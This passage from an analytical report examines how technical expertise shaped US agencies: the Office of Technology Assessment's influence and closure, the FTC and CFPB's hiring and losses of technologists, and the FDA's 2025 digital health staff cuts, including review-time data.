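The Office's report on the polygraph, or lie detector, is less closely connected to the law that followed. In February 1983 a House committee asked the Office of Technology Assessment to review the evidence, when the Reagan administration was planning to test many more federal employees. The Office found no scientific support for using polygraphs to screen staff. In criminal investigations, polygraphs detected deception better than chance, but their error rates could be considerable. In 1988 the Employee Polygraph Protection Act stopped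 most private employers from screening job applicants with lie detectors. Cross (1989), in *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988*, estimated that the law eliminated 85% of existing tests.

The New Atlantis gives the report much of the credit for the Act. Kennedy cited the Office for the claim that 25% of examiners' conclusions were wrong, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Votes Ban on Polygraph Tests for Job Applicants*, but he had sat on the Office's board from the beginning. The same article mentions complaints from trade unions and civil liberties campaigners. The American Polygraph Association (1988), which had no reason to favour the Office, attributed the Act to more than 25 years of federal bills, hearings and disputes.

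The Act also exempted government employers, as *Legal Trends and the Lie Detector* (1988) explains, although the government's plans were the background to the committee's request. The Senate passed the bill 69 to 27 and the House passed it 254 to 158, according to the CIA's *Senate Passage of Polygraph Legislation* (1988). Given these wide margins, the report probably gave the bill's supporters a useful authority to cite but did not decide the result.

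The Office's effect on missile defence is harder to trace. In 1984 it published a paper on President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative by the physicist Ashton Carter, who worked under contract and without the usual advisory panel. Carter concluded that the chance of the defence working as advertised was too remote to guide national policy. Fuller reports in 1985 and 1988 were also pessimistic. The New Atlantis says the 1988 report gave Democrats arguments for scaling back the programme, but doesn't identify any specific cut that followed.

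The reports did draw political criticism. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised the Office's independence and quality controls but accused it of political bias on missile defence. Three outside analysts commended Carter's paper after the director asked them to review it, but Heritage called them unsympathetic to missile defence. By 1988 Senator Jesse Helms was saying that the Office had given up any pretence of objectivity.

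The largest claims for the Office come from its supporters. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Annual Report to the Congress* (1996) reprints a letter in which Kennedy says that the Office saved the government money many times over, but he gives no figure. It also reprints a tribute from the board's Republican chairman, Amo Houghton, who says the Office's studies made clear that the end of the Soviet bloc's planned economies was inevitable.

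Blair's account of the Clean Air Act debate is more modest and easier to believe. He told Statecraft that after the Office published its first report on the subject, committee staff from both parties came back to ask how particular provisions would affect a given state. Permanent employees can answer such questions months later, when a contractor may have moved on. This kind of help rarely leaves a public record, nor do decisions to drop a bill on the Office's advice, so the documented cases probably understate the Office's influence.

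### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won both chambers in November 1994 after promising to cut Congress's own spending. The Office accounted for only about 1% of that spending, but closing it let them say they had eliminated an entire agency. They also had older complaints about its work.

One complaint was that the Office was slow. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said that its reports too often arrived well after Congress had made its decisions. A former employee replied that the Office mostly worked on "termites in the basement" problems, which could wait. The Office could also publish within weeks of a workshop when Congress faced a deadline, as it did with the collision-avoidance report. But that report addressed a narrow question, and Blair, who defends the Office, counts timeliness among the reasons it closed.

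Accounts from former employees give the charge of bias some support. They told The New Atlantis that 80% to 90% of their colleagues were Democrats. One said that analysts who disliked an idea would find every valid technical reason it would be hard to carry out, but no evidence of political or economic reasons to try it. A report written that way could mislead without containing a false statement. These analysts resemble the policy-minded "zealots" in Gailmard and Patty's model.

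Many Republicans trusted the Office. In 1991 a joint project of two think tanks, the American Enterprise Institute and the Brookings Institution, found that members of both parties considered it highly credible, according to Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019). The Republicans on its board, including Senator Orrin Hatch, campaigned to save it in 1995.

The Office had earned that trust by not taking sides. In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress*, the political scientist Bruce Bimber uses the Office to test the theory that experts' strategies depend on the structure of the institution they serve. An adviser with a single political master gains by being loyal. The Office answered to dozens of committees and to a board split evenly between the parties, so it would have lost support on one side if a report had openly taken the other. Its third director, John Gibbons,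 therefore declined to endorse legislation, and the Office lost its early reputation as Kennedy's instrument.

The Office's neutrality may also have left it without defenders. Cato Unbound argues that it had few enemies but no constituency, and that a less neutral Office might have survived with one party's backing. Kunkle had warned in 1995 that an office that avoided controversy risked becoming invisible. But one party's backing would probably not have helped that year, because the party most likely to provide it had just lost both chambers of Congress.

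Blair's explanation is more convincing. The Office worked for committee leaders. Ordinary members could not request a study, and the many newcomers in Congress barely knew it existed. The Congressional Research Service also had to stay neutral, but it served every member and it survived. GAO, Congress's auditor, survived too, though it lost 39% of its staff between 1992 and 1998. A neutral expert body can apparently survive if enough legislators use it.

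### What replaced it

Representative Ron Packard, who led the case for closure in the House, admitted that the Office had "done a good job" but argued that other bodies already did the same work or could take it over. Their record after 1995 is the best test of that claim.

GAO published its first technology assessment, on using biometrics at the border, in November 2002. By April 2020 it had published 16, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Office in its mature years had published 20 to 30 reports a year. The comparison is a little unfair to GAO, because many of its ordinary audits also deal with technology and many of the Office's reports were not full assessments. Even so, the gap is hard to reconcile with the claim of serious duplication. An outside review suggested that the biometrics report was only minimally useful to Congress, perhaps because GAO had little experience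 in policy analysis.

The Congressional Research Service usually completes its work in hours, days or weeks, much faster than the Office did, so it has little time for long studies with outside panels. In 1999 it moved many of its science analysts into units for subjects such as energy and health. Blair believes this diluted its technical capacity, but its managers believed the move made their analysis more comprehensive.

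The National Academies, which bring eminent scientists together to advise the government, hired about fifty of the Office's former employees. Congress asked them for more studies at first, but one analysis found that its requests soon fell back to their earlier level. The Academies' panels usually have to agree on a recommendation, which works better for scientific questions than for choices between competing interests. Their studies often take longer than the Office's did.

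In 2019 GAO created a larger team for Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics. It started with 49 people and planned to grow to as many as 140, about the size of the Office's permanent staff. But the team also audits federal science programmes. Blair told Statecraft that GAO's work still lacked the Office's strengths in peer review and access to outside advisers. Washington Monthly's *How Congress Got Smart on Tech* (2023) described the team as a "little office" that would grow only if it earned legislators' trust.

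Congress never repealed the law that established the Office, so it could probably reopen it just by voting the money. Several attempts have failed:

- In 2001 Representative Rush Holt, a physicist and Democrat, found 87 co-sponsors for a bill to restore its funding, but almost all were Democrats.
- In 2004 the House rejected a proposal to spend $30m on a technology assessment centre inside GAO.
- In 2019 the House approved $6m for the Office itself, but the final budget left the money out.

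Also in 2019, the National Academy of Public Administration completed a study that Congress had ordered and recommended strengthening GAO and the Congressional Research Service and appointing a science adviser for Congress. The Academy did not evaluate reopening the Office because it interpreted Congress's actions over two decades to mean that GAO should do this work. The R Street Institute's *Testimony concerning prospects for increasing scientific and technical expertise in Congress* describes support in both parties for more expertise but no consensus on how to provide it. The Office was still closed in April 2023, when Washington Monthly called it "defunct".

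It is harder to tell whether legislation got worse after the office closed, because there is no agreed measure of a law's quality. In 2019 Harvard's Belfer Center blamed gaps in Congress's expertise for ineffective or missing laws on science and technology, but it did not reach this judgement by comparing laws passed before and after 1995. The Academy's study instead measured Congress's capacity, and found that committee staff fell by 38% between 1981 and 2015 and that Congress held 63% fewer hearings in 2015–16 than in 1979–80.

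Those declines make the effect of the closure hard to isolate. With fewer committee staff to read reports and draft bills, Congress would probably have used technical advice less even if the Office had stayed open. Several European countries copied the Office, but their legislatures differ from Congress in too many other ways to serve as a comparison group.

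## What have technologists changed at the Federal Trade Commission?

Technologists at the Federal Trade Commission have more chances to change what firms do than those at the Office of Technology Assessment had. The commission can demand a company's records, take the company to court and check for years afterwards whether it is obeying an order, while the office could only advise.

The FTC employed scientific staff long before it hired software specialists. In 1940 it created a Medical Advisory Division to assess advertisers' claims about food, drugs and cosmetics. In 1953, according to the FTC's own history, this became a Division of Scientific Opinions, whose duties included testing samples of products under investigation.

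### From a mobile unit to an Office of Technology

In 2010 the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection set up a Mobile Tech Unit to help it understand the problems that came with smartphones. The unit later became the Office of Technology Research and Investigation, which supported investigations and did its own research. It studied how soon criminals misuse data after a breach, whether Facebook delivered adverts in a discriminatory way, and what viewing data smart television makers collect. In 2011 the FTC also created the post of Chief Technologist to advise on strategy and individual cases. Eight people had held the post by March 2024.

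The FTC still had few technologists in May 2019, when a member of Congress complained to its chairman, Joseph Simons, that he had not appointed a chief technologist and that only five people at the agency were identified as technologists. According to the transcript (U.S. House of Representatives, 2019), the FTC had 40 full-time staff for privacy and data security, while Britain's Information Commissioner's Office had about 500 employees.

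By the autumn of 2021 the FTC had nine technologists, according to Digiday's *As the FTC takes aim at tech giants*. It had just lost its top technologist, Erie Meyer, who had joined only that June. Having so few technologists may make it harder to keep them. One person told Digiday that nobody wants to be the only technologist in the privacy division and have to answer every colleague's questions.

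In February 2023 the commissioners voted to create an Office of Technology, a central unit that works for both the consumer protection and the competition staff. The agency planned to hire about 12 people, roughly doubling its number of technologists, according to Popular Science's *The FTC is trying to get more tech-savvy*. That implies a total of about 24, or about 2% of the FTC's 1,292 full-time-equivalent staff in the 2024 fiscal year.

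In February 2025, Jake Denton, a technology policy researcher from the Heritage Foundation, replaced Stephanie Nguyen as the FTC's technology chief, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *FTC hires Heritage Foundation policy alum as tech chief* (2025). Early that year the FTC also dismissed around a dozen employees. Nextgov/FCW's *FTC removes around a dozen staff* lists the Office of Technology among the four units affected but does not say how many worked there. By December, Ian Mason was the office's acting head, according to the FTC's *Organization Chart* (2025), and the FTC still listed Mason as acting head in May 2026.

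These changes were part of a wider contraction. About 250 people left the FTC in the 2025 fiscal year, nearly double the usual number, after it offered staff incentives to leave. The FTC Office of Inspector General's *FY 2025 Report on the FTC's Top Management and Performance Challenges* (2026) says the agency later began recruiting lawyers, paralegals and statisticians. In June 2026 the chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that he needed money to hire economists, lawyers and paralegals. GovCIO Media's *FTC CIO Mark Gray Departs After 6 Years* reports that the agency's chief information officer also left in 2026, but he worked mainly on the FTC's own computer systems.

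| Date | Stage | Technologists | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Mobile Tech Unit | No figure | FTC |
| 2011 | First Chief Technologist | No figure | FTC |
| 2019 | No chief technologist in post | 5 | U.S. House of Representatives |
| 2021 | Erie Meyer leaves | 9 | Digiday |
| 2023 | Office of Technology opens | About 12, with plans for about 24 | Popular Science |
| 2025–26 | Dismissals and two changes of leader | No figure | Nextgov/FCW, FTC |

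The counts may define "technologist" differently, since the Office of Technology's staff included user researchers and investigative journalists as well as engineers and data scientists. The FTC's budget tables have no separate line for the office, so it is unclear how many technologists remain, though there are probably fewer than in 2024.

### What a technologist does in a case

Technologists usually contribute first to the questions the FTC asks a company. The FTC can send a company a civil investigative demand, a legal order to produce documents, data or answers. In its hypothetical investigation of a digital platform, the FTC suggests asking how far the platform shares data among its own lines of business, and how those uses relate to its original purpose for collecting the data. If a platform took people's addresses to deliver parcels and then used them to target adverts, the answer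 could show that it had broken a promise to its customers.

Another suggested question for the FTC is whether businesses that handle health, financial or location data use the platform's tracking pixels in ways that risk exposing that data. Tracking pixels are small pieces of code on a web page that send another company information about visits to the page. The question brings in firms that the lawyers might not have considered part of the case.

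The FTC suggests asking what inputs, variables and parameters a pricing algorithm has, and how the platform develops and uses it. The inputs can determine the kind of case, because using rivals' confidential prices may raise concerns about price-fixing, while using a customer's browsing history is more likely to raise concerns about privacy or unfair treatment.

Questions about anonymisation need similar care, because a firm may call data anonymised when it can still be used to identify people. Hashing, for example, turns an email address into a string of characters, and the same method always turns the same address into the same string. If an online pharmacy sends an advertising firm the string for Ana's address, and the advertising firm has hashed her address in the same way, it can match the two strings and link her pharmacy visit to its profile of her, even though the pharmacy never sent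 the address itself. A technologist would ask which method the firm uses and who else holds matching strings.

Next, the technologist can compare the company's answers with what the product does. In 1999, the FTC opened an Internet Lab where staff could look for fraud and save copies of websites as evidence for court. Its successor also supplies devices and software for investigations. To check the answer about pixels, a technologist could open an account with made-up health details, visit several pages on a test phone and record what the phone sends to other companies. This would show what data leaves the phone, but not what happens to that data on the company's servers.

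To learn that, staff need the company's logs, databases or code. A log might show that a supposedly deleted record was still in use a month later. The FTC's sample job description for technologists includes analysing large data sets in languages such as Python and SQL, making sure that the data the agency requests will serve the investigation, and keeping enough documentation for somebody else to reproduce the results, which the company's own experts are likely to try to do.

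Technologists also need equipment for this work, and their skills are of limited use if the agency can't run their queries. The FTC told Congress in its *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Justification* that its own storage could not meet the needs of current investigations, and asked for $3.2m, partly to move large data sets to the cloud.

If the evidence suggests a violation, technologists help the lawyers develop their theory of the case. They may also testify or help find an outside expert who can. The FTC Office of Inspector General reports that the Bureau of Competition used in-house experts in 18 cases between 2022 and 2025, a significant increase that helped control the cost of outside witnesses. It doesn't say how many of these experts were technologists, and in competition cases many were probably economists.

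The last task is to draft a remedy that somebody can check. An order to delete named data sets and their backups by a certain date, and to record every firm that receives new data, gives a later inspector specific requirements to compare with the logs and leaves less room for argument than an order to "protect location data." The FTC has also ordered companies, including Amazon's Alexa and Ring businesses, to delete models or algorithms trained on data they had improperly obtained or kept. Deleting only the data would have let them keep a product built from it.

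### Enforcement cases and an outside assessor

The FTC's best-known cases in this period reveal more about the technical questions it faced than about who answered them. *Technology is at an Inflection Point* (2025) lists the FTC's technology work from June 2021 to January 2025, usually giving each case a line or two. One entry covers Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that the FTC banned from using facial recognition and required to delete data. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid's system had wrongly accused people, including children, of shoplifting, and that most of those accused were people of colour.

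Such a system needs testing because it can be highly accurate and still produce mostly false alerts. Suppose 10,000 people enter a store's branches in a week, and ten of them are on its list of suspected shoplifters. The system recognises all ten and wrongly matches only 1% of everyone else, which is about 100 people. About ten in every eleven alerts would then be false, although the seller could truthfully call the system 99% accurate. A technologist would ask for the number of false alerts in real stores and break it down by race and age. It is unclear from the FTC's entry on Rite Aid whether the agency's own staff made such a calculation.

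The FTC alleged that General Motors and its OnStar service collected and sold precise location and driving data from millions of vehicles without adequately telling drivers or getting their consent. Insurers can use such data to set premiums. The FTC's order bars the companies from giving the data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. To prove a case like this, investigators have to trace the data from the car to the buyer, and to enforce the order they have to find out whether the companies have stopped giving the data to those agencies. Technologists could do this work by reading transfer logs, or lawyers could do it by reading sales contracts, but the FTC credits neither group in its list.

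Ascend Ecom is one of eight companies the FTC lists under Operation AI Comply, its 2024 sweep against deceptive claims about AI. The FTC alleged that Ascend falsely claimed its AI tools would help customers quickly earn thousands of dollars a month from online shops. According to the FTC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*, the settlement banned Ascend from selling business opportunities and imposed a $25m judgment, partly suspended because the defendants could not pay it. An investigator could test much of Ascend's claim by comparing the promised earnings with what customers actually earned, without examining the AI.

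Technical testing mattered more in a later case against Workado, which advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said independent testing found it was 53% accurate, while a coin toss would be right about 50% of the time. Because the testing was independent, the case shows the value of a technical test but not necessarily of employing someone who can run one.

The Office of Technology's part is better documented in a 2023 inquiry into cloud computing. Its staff worked with lawyers from both bureaus to choose the topics, design a public request for information, hold a panel and analyse the replies. They identified themes such as fees for moving data out of a cloud service, contracts with a minimum spend and the risk of many businesses depending on a single provider. The inquiry probably improved the FTC's knowledge of the market, but its direct result was an analysis,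 not a change in any company's behaviour.

The FTC relied on outsiders to check compliance with its 2012 privacy order against Facebook. Facebook had to hire an independent assessor to report every two years, for 20 years, on whether its privacy programme worked. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5bn to settle the FTC's allegations that it had violated that order. The settlement still required an outside assessor but barred the assessor from relying mainly on assertions by Facebook's management.

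It is uncertain whether in-house technologists would have caught the problems earlier. But David Vladeck, a former director of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said in September 2021 that the agency was especially short of technologists who could oversee firms' compliance with its orders, a shortage he called an "endemic problem" (Bloomberg Law, *Past FTC Officials Back Resource Boost for Consumer Privacy Work*, 2021). Even when an assessor does most of the checking, the agency needs someone who can tell a thorough assessment from a superficial one.

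### Was the FTC more effective with more technologists?

The January 2025 list is long, and it includes remedies that an agency without technical knowledge might not have thought of, such as making companies delete models. But it lists outputs under a single leadership, and it begins 20 months before the Office of Technology opened. The FTC announced its ban on SpyFone, a company it accused of secretly tracking people through their phones, in September 2021, when it had about nine technologists. Another entry, the monopoly case against Meta, began in 2020 under Simons.

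The FTC changed in other ways too. Its annual funding rose from $310m in the 2019 fiscal year to $430m in 2023, which allowed it to hire about 175 people, according to the inspector general. The 12 planned technologists would equal about 7% of that number. A new chair, Lina Khan, also arrived in 2021 with more ambitious aims. In a blog post introducing the list, the FTC credited lawyers, investigators, economists and analysts as well as technologists, which makes it impossible to separate the technologists' contribution.

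The number of cases may be the wrong measure of success. The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, argues in *Building Technical Expertise in the Federal Trade Commission* that technical staff should help the FTC choose priorities, understand the trade-offs in product design and measure harm more accurately, not necessarily bring or win more cases. On this view, a technologist who persuades colleagues to drop a weak case has done the job well. The number of problems reported may likewise be the wrong measure of the training that made some FDA investigators less likely to report them.

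After new leadership took over in January 2025, the FTC's priorities included children's safety online, what it calls censorship by large technology companies, and deceptive health claims about the treatment of gender dysphoria in children. It continued to bring technical cases. Disney agreed to pay $10m over the collection of data from children who watched its videos on YouTube. The FTC also alleged that an app from Apitor, a maker of toy robots, let a third party in China collect children's locations without their parents' consent. The order requires Apitor to make sure any outside software it uses follows the children's privacy rules. A technologist could detect this kind of violation by recording an app's traffic, although the FTC doesn't say how it found this one.

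Congress also gave the agency new technical work. Since May 2026 the Take It Down Act has required online platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a request from a person who did not consent to their publication. The FTC estimated in 2025 that enforcement would cost $10m in the first year, including 19 staff and secure systems for sensitive evidence. The agency said in its *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) that it was still looking for people with the relevant skills a month before its powers took effect.

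The FTC's consumer protection figures for the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years do not give a consistent picture.

| Consumer protection output | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints filed in federal court | 43 | 40 |
| Permanent injunctions and orders | 71 | 49 |
| Redress and repayment ordered | $559m | Over $1.8bn |
| Civil penalties | $70m | Over $1bn |
| Matters reviewed for compliance with orders | Over 380 | Over 360 |
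| Reports published | 14 | 9 |

One could cite the fall in orders and reports as evidence that the FTC had weakened, or argue from the money that it had grown stronger. Most of that money came from one settlement, in which Amazon agreed to pay a $1bn penalty and $1.5bn in refunds over claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without their consent and made cancelling difficult. If the 2025 total includes the refunds, redress from all other cases was only about $300m, less than in 2024. The FTC sued Amazon in June 2023, under Khan, so both she and her successor can claim credit for the settlement.

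Results from the 2025 fiscal year are also hard to attribute to one leadership, because the year began in October 2024, nearly four months before the leadership changed, and investigations often take longer than that. During the year the agency also lost many lawyers, and the president removed a commissioner. Planned staffing in the privacy division fell from 71 to 63 for 2026, so its technologists would have fewer lawyers to work with. A later fall in privacy cases could therefore have several causes.

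Measures closer to an outcome are inconclusive. Complaints about unwanted calls were 52% lower in 2025 than in 2021, a period that covers both leaderships. The FTC credits its enforcement, but people may also have stopped bothering to complain, or phone companies may have blocked more calls. The FTC received 840,409 reports of scammers impersonating businesses, officials or other people in the first nine months of 2025, almost as many as in all of 2024. A consumer agency can do well against one kind of fraud and badly against another, and it is hard to tell from either figure what a couple of dozen technologists contributed.

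### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which oversees financial products such as mortgages and payment apps, gave technologists a more formal role in its casework than the FTC did. CFPB supervisors can monitor certain firms, an authority most FTC staff lack. The CFPB's *Technologists wanted* describes a pilot, begun in February 2022, that placed data scientists in the bureau's supervision and enforcement teams. Later that year the bureau planned to add about 25 designers, product managers, user experience experts and engineers, according to Nextgov's *CFPB expands technologist hiring program* (2022). Its chief technologist was Erie Meyer, who had left the FTC the year before.

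At the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), senior technologists reported to the directors of supervision and enforcement, and junior ones worked within project teams and met the chief technologist regularly. The CFPB's *Hiring technologists to protect consumers* explains that the bureau did not expect technologists to be experts in financial law, so it paired them with lawyers and market specialists. The technologists analysed the algorithms that lenders and other firms use to decide which products a customer may have, and studied how companies make money from data about people's purchases. They also helped design remedies that would change a firm's incentives.

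On 13 February 2025 the bureau fired as many as 20 technologists. Meyer, who had resigned six days earlier, told the news site Context that these were all or nearly all of the bureau's technologists. They had been investigating chatbots, confusing website designs and whether firms clearly explained how AI tools reached decisions on mortgages and student loans.

After it began hiring technologists in 2022, the CFPB ordered several companies to make multimillion-dollar payments, including Block, which runs Cash App, and Apple and Goldman Sachs over the Apple credit card. That timing doesn't show that the technologists were responsible, and their firings don't show how much they mattered either. When the thrift supervisors in Little Rock resigned, the rules and the rest of the system stayed in place, but at the CFPB, the administration dismissed scores of other employees and halted much of the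 bureau's work at about the same time. An investigation into Meta's alleged use of financial data for advertising and a dispute over the supervision of Google Pay were left in doubt, but they might have stalled even if every technologist had stayed.

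## What happened when the Food and Drug Administration built and then cut its digital health staff?

Two days after the CFPB fired its technologists, the FDA began dismissing people who review medical software. The effects should be easier to see at the FDA, because it decides on thousands of medical devices a year and publishes how long each review office takes.

Firms also have more reason to want expert staff at the FDA than at the FTC. A company under FTC investigation may be glad if the investigators don't understand its product. But a company waiting for FDA permission to sell a device loses money during the wait, and a reviewer who doesn't understand the device may take longer or ask for unnecessary tests. After the dismissals, the device industry's trade association, AdvaMed, warned that non-experts would make "slower and potentially inappropriately conservative decisions", according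 to Fierce Biotech's *Trump administration layoffs hit FDA's device center*.

Device makers also pay for much of the expertise. Every five years they negotiate a deal with the FDA in which they pay fees and the agency promises to meet deadlines and hire staff. The FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* puts the fees at $420m in the 2025 fiscal year. The fees paid for the equivalent of 952 full-time staff in the office that evaluates devices, while the government's budget paid for 224.

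Fees may shield experts from budget cuts, but they also influence what the experts work on. The main targets in the deal concern speed. The FDA presented a draft of the next deal in August 2026. The trade publication MedTech Dive (2026) reported that industry leaders broadly supported it, but patient groups wanted more emphasis on the safety of devices already on sale. Companies can want competent reviewers but still prefer that they spend their time on approvals.

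### How the FDA reviews a device that uses machine learning

In September 2020 the FDA opened a Digital Health Center of Excellence inside its medical device centre. The unit advises reviewers on software, trains staff and develops policy, but the review offices for each medical field still decide on individual products. Bakul Patel was the unit's founding director. Troy Tazbaz, a former executive at the software company Oracle, succeeded him and stayed for two years, according to Citeline's *Digital Health Head, AI Leader Tazbaz Leaves US FDA*.

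Most devices that use AI reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which a firm shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. A new type of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route, and the riskiest devices need premarket approval. In the 2025 fiscal year, the average 510(k) review took 104 hours of staff time, compared with 717 for a De Novo review and 2,077 for a premarket approval. The FDA says one to six or more specialists may join a review, including experts in software and cybersecurity.

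If a firm wanted to sell software that finds signs of stroke on brain scans, a reviewer would ask where the training scans came from and whether any of the same patients appear in the test data. If they do, the software may score well by recognising patients it has already seen. The reviewer would also ask who decided which test scans showed a stroke, because the measured accuracy can only be as reliable as those judgements.

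The next step is to break the results down by patient group, hospital and type of scanner. Suppose the software detects strokes in 95% of 900 stroke patients from one group and 70% of 100 from another. Its overall score is 92.5%, which hides the poor result in the smaller group. Small groups also give uncertain results. If the software finds 18 of 20 strokes, its measured success rate is 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 68% to 99%. A reviewer with some statistical training would notice this and might ask for more patients.

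A firm can also change a model after it goes on sale, for instance by retraining it on scans from a new machine. A significant change normally needs a new application. In December 2022 Congress explicitly allowed the FDA to approve planned changes in advance, and in December 2024 the FDA published final guidance on such plans for AI. In its plan, the firm describes the changes it intends to make, says how it will test each one and what score the new version must reach, and assesses the risks. If the retrained model passes, the firm can release it without returning to the FDA. A reviewer therefore has to judge a test for a model that doesn't exist yet, which probably takes more skill than checking finished results.

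### What the expertise produced

The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. The earliest entry dates from 1995. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* counted ten authorisations in the first ten years and 253 in 2024. The real total is probably higher, because the FDA finds devices by searching public summaries for AI-related terms and, as IntuitionLabs notes, warns that the list isn't comprehensive.

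These numbers measure output and depend heavily on how many firms apply. They were already rising before 2020, so it is hard to say how many of the devices would have reached the market without the digital health unit. The guidance on planned changes is easier to credit to specialists, because writing it required working out what a sensible plan for retraining a model would contain.

A more ambitious pilot failed after running into legal limits that more technologists could not have removed. In 2017 the FDA chose nine companies, including Apple, Samsung and Roche, to test a plan to certify software makers instead of their products. The FDA would examine how a company designed, tested and monitored its software, and a trusted company could then sell lower-risk products after a lighter review or none. The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022. It said in its final report that it had struggled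 to carry out the approach under its existing legal powers, had been able to try it on only a limited number of products, and would need new legislation to go further.

### Who left in 2025

The staff dismissed in February 2025 were probationary employees. Most had been in their jobs for less than two years, but some were long-serving staff who had recently changed position. Eglovitch (2025), in *Experts*, quotes a lawyer who said the device centre lost 200 people, about half of them in jobs partly funded by fees. Pink Sheet's *Weekend US FDA Layoffs Cost Device Center* reported that scores of those dismissed across the FDA worked on AI and digital health, including researchers who helped evaluate imaging devices. The office for neurological devices lost about 20 people, some of whom had been reviewing brain implants from Elon Musk's Neuralink and its potential competitors.

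The FDA soon called many of the dismissed staff back. AdvaMed had complained to the health department, and dismissing people whose salaries came partly from industry saved taxpayers less than it appeared to. Either may have influenced the decision, but this has not been established.

In late March the health department announced 3,500 more job cuts at the FDA and said it would spare device reviewers and inspectors. The layoffs began on 1 April. MedTech Dive reported that the device centre's management and communications offices lost the most people. The cuts also included leaders of the office that runs the device review, recall and injury-reporting programmes. Reviewers kept their jobs but lost some of the people who handled travel, training and records.

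The centre lost several senior people within a few months:

- Tazbaz resigned as head of the digital health unit shortly before the February dismissals.
- The administration fired Ross Segan, who ran the office that evaluates devices, in February.
- Douglas Kelly, a deputy director for science, left in March.
- Sean Boyd, who ran the regulatory programmes office, retired from the uniformed health service in April. He had planned to return to the same job as a civilian, but a hiring freeze cancelled the offer.

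The centre's director, Michelle Tarver, stayed. The FDA as a whole lost about 21% of its workforce between September 2024 and January 2026, according to MedTech Dive (2026). MedTech Dive asked the health department several times for the device centre's headcount but did not get it. According to the section on time sheets in the FDA's report to Congress, the centre had 1,782 employees on 30 September 2025, compared with the "more than 2,000" that Fierce Biotech gave in February. That is a fall of at least 11%, about half the rate for the FDA as a whole.

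Fees probably explain part of the difference. In the office that evaluates devices, staff time funded by the government's budget fell by the equivalent of 93 full-time employees in the 2025 fiscal year, but staff time funded by fees rose by 72, so the total fell by less than 2%. That fiscal year began in October 2024, so a reviewer dismissed in mid-February still counts as more than a third of a full-time employee. In these figures, a new recruit also counts the same as a machine-learning specialist.

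### Did reviews become slower?

The cuts resemble the move of the thrift supervisors from Little Rock in one respect. The administration chose whom to cut by how recently they had started their jobs, not by how quickly their office reviewed devices. If some offices therefore lost more specialists than others, comparing the offices could show what the specialists had contributed.

Radiology is the best field to examine because most AI devices belong to it, according to MedTech Dive. The table shows the average number of days from a 510(k) application to a decision, grouped by the fiscal year in which the FDA received the application. The data come from the FDA's *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026), which covers decisions through June 2026.

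| Review office | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole device centre | 141.5 | 143.6 | 141.2 |
| Radiology | 135.0 | 141.9 | 149.8 |
| Neurology and physical medicine | 156.3 | 155.7 | 141.5 |

Radiology reviews took about eight days longer in 2025, while the centre's average review time fell by about two days. The difference-in-differences method gives an apparent effect of ten days. But radiology had also slowed by about five days relative to the centre the year before, when there were no cuts. If that trend would have continued anyway, the cuts account for only about five days. Even five days may overstate their effect, because the radiology office also reviews ordinary scanners, and firms may have been submitting more complicated software.

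By contrast, the neurology office lost about 20 people, received 27% more applications than in 2024, and still appears to have decided them two weeks faster. Some of that improvement may disappear, because at the end of June 2026 the office had not yet decided 16 of the applications it received in 2025, all of them at least nine months old. If all 16 receive a decision and take about 450 days on average, the office will have been no faster than in 2024. The return of dismissed reviewers may also have limited the damage from the cuts.

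The FDA has so far met the main deadline it agreed with industry, although lawyers predicted in February 2025 that it would miss its deadlines. It promised to decide 95% of 510(k) applications within 90 days, and it has done so for 98% of those it received in the 2025 fiscal year, compared with 99% in each of the two years before. However, the 90-day clock stops when a reviewer sends questions to the firm, so an overworked office can meet the deadline while firms wait longer.

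A separate target covers the total wait, including the firm's own time. The 2025 target was 112 days, and the FDA is very likely to miss it, with an average of 141. But it also missed the 2024 target of 124 days, taking 139 by the method agreed with industry, and it decided most of those applications before the cuts.

Later figures show more delay. In the first half of 2026, the average 510(k) clearance took roughly 156 days, seven or eight more than a year earlier, according to an analysis by the investment bank BTIG reported by MedTech Dive (2026). Premarket approvals took 599 days on average, up from 402, although there were only 23 of them and a few very slow cases raised the average. The number of 510(k) clearances was still on course to rise by 2.5% for the year. The FDA seems to have kept up its output but taken longer to review each product, as one might expect with fewer staff.

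### What changed inside the reviews

Review times are a poor measure of the quality of the decisions. Accounts from lawyers and former staff help, though lawyers mostly hear from unhappy clients. Several told MedTech Dive that the FDA's advice had become less consistent. One company agreed with the FDA on how to analyse its AI's performance, but the agency changed its expectations a year later. Other firms had a more cautious reviewer take over halfway through an application. Some received letters that listed faults in an application without enough detail to correct them.

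These complaints fit AdvaMed's prediction that inexperienced reviewers would be slow and cautious. The radiology figures support it only weakly. The FDA took about three of the eight extra days and the firms took five, which is consistent with firms having more trouble answering the FDA's questions. But the office rejected a smaller share of devices as not equivalent to an existing product, 1.1% compared with 2.6% the year before, although these shares represent only five and eleven devices.

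In Eglovitch's report, Michael Gaba, the lawyer who estimated the number of dismissals, instead predicted that the remaining staff would avoid controversy and become reluctant to demand extra clinical studies. If he was right, the cuts would have made some reviews quicker and less thorough. Average review times could then stay much the same while both kinds of mistake became more common, and nobody would notice the missing studies until patients were using the devices.

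The centre also had less time for work without a deadline. It authorised 124 novel devices in 2025, up from 120 the year before, but published fewer policy documents, according to MedTech Dive. The drop in policy documents may matter more for AI than for older products, because AI has fewer settled standards for firms and reviewers to follow.

### Why 2025 is a poor natural experiment

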